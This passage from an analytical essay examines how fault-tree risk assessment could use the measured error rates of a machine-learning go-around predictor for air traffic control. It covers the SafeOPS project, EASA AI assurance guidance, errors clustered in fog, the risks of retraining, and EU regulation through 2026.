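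The 2022 evaluation recommended real-time prediction as the next step. Zuazo Angulo has since developed an interface that makes such predictions for active flights, and describes the approach in a master's thesis as viable and effective, especially when developers tailor it to a particular airport. A tower could run such a predictor in the background for a year and compare its alerts with what the aircraft did. It would have to do this before showing the alerts to controllers, because a controller who responded to a false alert by ordering a go-around would make the alert come true.

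## AI assurance rules and the model's limits, 2021 to 2026

Running the predictor in the background would show how often it is wrong. That error rate is one part of AI assurance, the evidence that an AI system does its intended job reliably. EASA published its first usable guidance on the subject in December 2021, when SafeOPS was half finished. In October 2022, Beller and colleagues recorded which of the guidance's objectives the project had met.

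### What SafeOPS had left open

SafeOPS had described the tool, its users and their tasks well. It had not assessed information security or ethics, written safety requirements for the AI component, or thoroughly investigated its reliability. EASA also asks for a safety assessment of the whole AI system, but the project had done only the scoping that normally comes before one, without data on the software's performance.

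Beller and colleagues added seven guidelines. The sixth is that developers should examine every possible output and its effect on the operation, including false alerts and missed events. SafeOPS itself only partly met this guideline, because its mid-air template has no event for a missed go-around that catches the controller unprepared.

Under the first guideline, developers should look for a solution without AI. Beller and colleagues admit that a simple detector of go-arounds already under way, which some controllers had suggested, would be easier to introduce for economic and regulatory reasons. They kept to prediction because it was the project's topic and because, judging from the workshops, it offered more than detection.

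A fault tree would allow a comparison. In the earlier invented case, an alert halved the controller's time pressure in the 20% of go-arounds that the tool predicted, and the average chance of mishandling a go-around fell from 0.10 to 0.092. A detector would achieve the same if it reduced time pressure by only a tenth in every go-around, from 0.40 to 0.36:

0.02 × (10 × 0.36 + 1) = 0.092

The predictor has the advantage over a detector in poor visibility and heavy traffic, where an early alert lets the controller hold the departure and prevent the conflict. A detector could only help the controller respond to the conflict sooner.

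### Evidence for the numbers in the tree

EASA's "learning assurance" requires developers of machine learning systems to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model works on data that was not used to train it. An analyst could use this evidence in several parts of an AIM tree.

One requirement is a defined operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the go-around predictor, the domain might specify the runways, a range of wind and visibility, and the data feeds that must be available. AIM's probabilities are averages over many approaches, and the domain determines which approaches to include. Defining a domain also means adding a base event to AIM, because a controller might act on an alert when conditions are outside the domain. Weather reports can be up to 20 minutes old, so both the controller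 and the software might be slow to detect that conditions have changed.

EASA made the operating domain central to learning assurance but gave developers little guidance on how to define it, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method.

Data requirements help make the precision and recall figures reliable. SafeOPS used an algorithm to label past approaches as landings or go-arounds, and go-arounds are so rare that even a low rate of labelling errors can seriously distort the data. If the algorithm had mislabelled one landing in 1,000 as a go-around, 100,000 approaches would have produced about 100 false go-arounds alongside 300 real ones. A quarter of the go-arounds used to train the software would then have been landings.

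The developers inspected samples of the approaches labelled as go-arounds to see whether any were wrongly labelled. There were far too many landings to inspect for missed go-arounds, so they compared their totals for certain months with an air navigation service provider's records. Beller and colleagues still call strict data requirements the most important open task, because outsiders need them to judge any claim about the software.

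EASA wants developers to keep test data separate from training data, and tests on such unseen data show how uncertain the error rates are. At Munich, a test on 100,000 approaches would produce about 69 alerts at 4 nautical miles, 60 of them correct. That is a precision of 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 93%. The number of false alerts, which an analyst needs for the event "Misleading go-around prediction" (RBY.1.2.4), could therefore be from 5 to 16 per 100,000 approaches.

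The interval applies to the software in the laboratory. SafeOPS prepared all its data after the flights, and Beller and colleagues leave it to future work to show that a computer can prepare them during an approach. EASA also expects developers to check that the model performs equally well after they convert it to run on its final hardware. If live data arrive late or incomplete, the tree needs the error rate of the installed system.

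Monitoring the tool in service can show whether the figures still hold. However, if a controller orders a go-around after every alert at 4 miles, every alert will look correct. An air traffic service could avoid this by withholding a random fifth of the alerts from the screen and recording what the aircraft did. Controllers would handle those approaches as they do today. At an airport with 200,000 landings a year and Munich's rates, this would give about 28 usable alerts a year. The service could also compare incoming data with the training data, which would show whether the data had changed but not whether the alerts had become less accurate.

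Explanations affect what the controller does with an alert. SafeOPS used SHAP, which divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. SHAP might attribute a high probability mainly to the aircraft's speed and the wind. A controller who knew that the wind had since dropped could then dismiss the alert. In the tree, this would reduce the probability that a false alert leads to a wrong assessment (RBY.1.3.1). But a plausible explanation could also make a false alert more convincing, so the analyst would have to test the effect with controllers.

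EASA distinguishes between controllers, who need a short explanation at the right moment, and engineers and investigators, who need much more detail. The detailed explanations may be more useful to AIM. If the system records its inputs and outputs, investigators can find out after an incident whether an alert was wrong, late or ignored, and the analyst can count these cases separately.

### Different data, different error rates

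An error rate holds only for data like those on which the developers measured it. The model in Rodrigues and Creen's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control* is an extreme example. It forecasts short-term risk, and its score of 0.93 means that it ranked a risky case above an ordinary one 93% of the time. But the data were synthetic, generated to reflect realistic workload, weather, staffing and airspace, so an analyst could not enter the model's error rate in a tree for a real control room. Workload and weather were the most important factors in the model, but that result reflects how the researchers generated the data as much as it reflects air traffic.

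Real data can also go out of date. The European plan that Beller and colleagues cite aims for 60% more traffic by 2035 than in 2012. Closer spacing between aircraft could lead controllers to order more go-arounds because the runway is still occupied, and the SafeOPS software cannot predict that kind. If 60 such cases were added to the 300 go-arounds in the earlier example, the software would still predict only 60, and its recall would drop from 20% to 17% even though no part of it had failed.

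A more immediate problem is that the tool's errors can cluster in certain weather. Suppose it has a precision of 90% in ordinary weather but only 60% in fog, and that a fifth of its alerts come in fog. Suppose also that one false alert in 100 leads the controller to clear another aircraft across the runway, and that the arriving crew fails to notice that aircraft in time in 1% of cases in ordinary weather and 20% in fog. The table shows the results for a million alerts, using these invented figures.

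| | Ordinary weather | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| False alerts | 80,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Wrong clearances to cross | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Conflicts the crew does not notice in time | 8 | 160 | 168 |

An analyst who assumed 90% precision in all weather would expect 48 such conflicts, but the true figure is 3.5 times as high. Using the correct overall precision of 84% would raise the estimate only to 77, because 1,600 clearances are wrong and crews fail to notice the crossing aircraft in an average of 4.8% of these cases. That estimate is still too low because the software makes more mistakes when crews are least able to catch them.

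A million alerts would take well over a billion approaches, so the absolute numbers mean little. The ratios do not depend on the guess that controllers act on one false alert in 100, as long as the proportion is the same in both kinds of weather.

### Separate rates for separate conditions

A defender of fault trees can reply that the table is a fault tree calculation. The analyst only has to work through the tree once for ordinary weather and once for fog, then add the results. This is the same remedy as calculating go-arounds with and without an alert separately, and it gives the right answer of 168.

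The tree can even help to set a requirement for the software. If the air traffic service would tolerate 60 such conflicts per million alerts, ordinary weather already accounts for 8, which leaves 52 for fog. At one wrong clearance per 100 false alerts and a 20% chance that the crew misses the danger, the software may give at most 26,000 false alerts in fog:

52 ÷ (0.01 × 0.20) = 26,000

That is 13% of the 200,000 alerts, so precision in fog must be at least 87%. This target is more useful to developers than an overall figure.

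Testing the target takes time because alerts in fog are rare. At Munich's rates, an airport with 200,000 landings a year would have about 138 alerts, 28 of them in fog. Showing 87% precision with 95% confidence would take at least 22 alerts in fog, all of them correct. If 12 out of 20 were correct, the true precision could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. That result would show that the software fell short, but the estimated number of false alerts in fog could still be far off.

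Splitting approaches once, by weather, is therefore feasible, but further splits soon leave too few cases in each group. Five two-way splits, such as fog or clear, busy or quiet, and heavy or light departure, produce 32 groups with about four alerts each per year. Even if all four alerts in a group were correct, the true precision could be as low as 47%. Developers could combine data from several years if neither the airport nor the software changed much over that period.

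The analyst must also know which conditions to analyze separately. Fog is an obvious one, but the software may do badly in a combination of conditions nobody has thought of, such as a certain wind with a temporary approach route. A search through past errors can find combinations that have already caused trouble, but not those that will first arise when procedures change.

So the reply succeeds for conditions that people can recognise in advance and that occur often enough to measure. The operating domain offers some protection in other conditions, because the service can switch the tool off in those its developers have not tested. In its 2021 guidance, EASA also asks developers to consider an additional layer of protection if the other evidence leaves too much risk. Beller and colleagues expect such a layer to be valuable when a go-around tool first enters service. In AIM, it would be another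 barrier. If the layer were a simple rule, such as one that blocks alerts when the weather report is missing, an analyst could inspect its causes of failure.

### After an update

Developers can respond to new traffic or weather by retraining the software on recent data. The new version may have a better average and still be more dangerous. Suppose an update raises precision in ordinary weather from 90% to 96.25% but lowers it in fog from 60% to 50%, while the number of alerts in each kind of weather stays the same. Overall precision rises from 84% to 87%. Conflicts fall from 8 to 3 in ordinary weather but rise from 160 to 200 in fog, so the total increases by about a fifth, from 168 to 203.

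An engineer who changes one rule in conventional software can often trace which functions depend on it, but retraining can alter the output for any combination of inputs, including those that the new data were not meant to improve. The analyst therefore cannot apply the old rates to the new version without testing it again, preferably on a fixed set of approaches that includes many in fog. Each new version also starts with no experience in service. With 28 alerts in fog a year, a service that updated the software every six months would never collect the 22 error-free alerts for any one version.

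Controllers' habits, however, carry over from one version of the tool to the next. A controller who has learned that the tool is reliable in fog may continue to trust a new version that is not. The analyst would have to reconsider both the rate of false alerts and the probability that a controller acts on one.

### Errors without a broken part

Some causes of a false alert fit easily under RBY.1.2.4, such as a wrong weather report, a faulty position broadcast by the aircraft, or late data. An analyst can draw each as a base event and find a rate for it.

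But most false alerts may have no such cause. The inputs are correct, the software behaves as trained, and the aircraft lands. SHAP might show that speed and wind contributed most to the prediction, but neither is a fault, since other aircraft with the same speed and wind do go around. The contributions describe how the model reached its output, and an analyst cannot turn them into base events that combine through AND and OR gates. STPA, the hazard analysis based on control loops, can describe how such an alert might lead to an unsafe clearance, but it does not supply the missing rate either.

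Opacity matters less if the analyst can measure the rate directly. A safety team with a long record of a radar's failures does not need to know every way the radar can fail. The same is true of the predictor as long as conditions and software stay the same. When either changes, the analyst needs to break the event down to find which part of the old record still applies. If a third of a radar's failures came from a power supply that engineers have replaced, the analyst can adjust that third. A false alert has no comparable part to adjust after the software learns from new data.

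Pilots have also objected to opaque software. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents them, criticised "black box" systems in response to EASA's proposed AI rules.

### The rules in late 2026

Those proposals grew out of the guidance that SafeOPS used. In March 2024, EASA extended that guidance from tools that assist people to systems that make decisions under human oversight. On 10 November 2025, the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would cover the individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released another draft of its guidance, which adds more AI techniques and systems that operate with no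 person present, and invited comments until 12 August.

In September 2026, EASA still listed both texts as proposals. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, names most of the problems described above, including changes in the data, updates, and people who trust a system too much or too little. It expects AI assurance to have "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment" and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they made that link. The paper does not prescribe a method. AIM could provide one, with the measured error rates as inputs to its events, but the SafeOPS templates do not include this step. Innaxis, a research institute that took part in SafeOPS, worked on approving digital assistants in the later SafeTeam project and expected probabilistic predictions to require new methods of risk assessment.

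EASA's paper also proposes that the amount of evidence required should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. For a new tool this is partly circular, because an analyst needs performance data to estimate the risk. The calculation for fog suggests that the analyst can work backwards from a tolerable risk to the necessary precision before the data exist, then revise the result as test results come in.

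The rules on human performance are less developed. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, presents the risk of losing skills as a separate objective and assigns overreliance to the guidance on human factors. These effects decided the go-around calculation, where a very small loss of preparation cancelled the tool's benefit. Such an objective would make developers look for the effect, but they would still have to measure it in a form that a fault tree can use.

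Regulation (EU) 2017/373 already requires air traffic services to assess a change to their "functional system" before they make it, whether or not the change involves AI. They must set safety criteria and specify how they will monitor whether the changed system continues to meet those criteria. EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) shows this system as comprising people, procedures and equipment. The assessment of a go-around predictor would therefore include the display, the rules for responding to an alert and the controllers' training. A criterion in AIM, such as no increase in losses of separation, suits this assessment well. EASA lists the regulation among the rules that the work on trustworthy AI may amend.

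Humm and Abate wrote in 2022 that ground systems needed no formal certification, but Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 has since introduced conformity assessment for air traffic equipment. EASA acknowledges in its slides that the link between this equipment and the provider's functional system "is not obvious". This could matter a great deal for a learned tool, because the manufacturer would have the fog test results that the air traffic service needs for its fault tree. If the manufacturer supplied only an average precision, the service's analysts would repeat the mistake in the fog example.

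A common standard could specify what the manufacturer has to supply. WG-114/G-34, a joint AI working group of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE, has been drafting one for machine learning in aviation. Waller lists the group among those EASA cooperates with.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, affects air traffic control mainly through aviation law. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes certain aviation rules. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements, which cover areas such as risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 made only a technical correction to the aviation article, but it also addressed which AI systems count as safety components.

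Under the compromise text from May in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety of persons". A system intended solely to assist users or improve performance has no safety function. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the later changes to the agreed text were mainly technical.

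A go-around predictor could fall inside or outside the definition, depending on how its supplier describes it. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SafeOPS* presents the tool as a way to make aviation safer, but adds that researchers were still studying whether its predictions were accurate enough. An AIM assessment that credits the tool with preventing losses of separation would also support that description. A supplier could hardly rely on that assessment and also claim that the tool merely assists the user. If the supplier sold it as a planning aid instead, it might fall outside the definition, but the air traffic service would still have to assess the change and might receive less evidence for that assessment.
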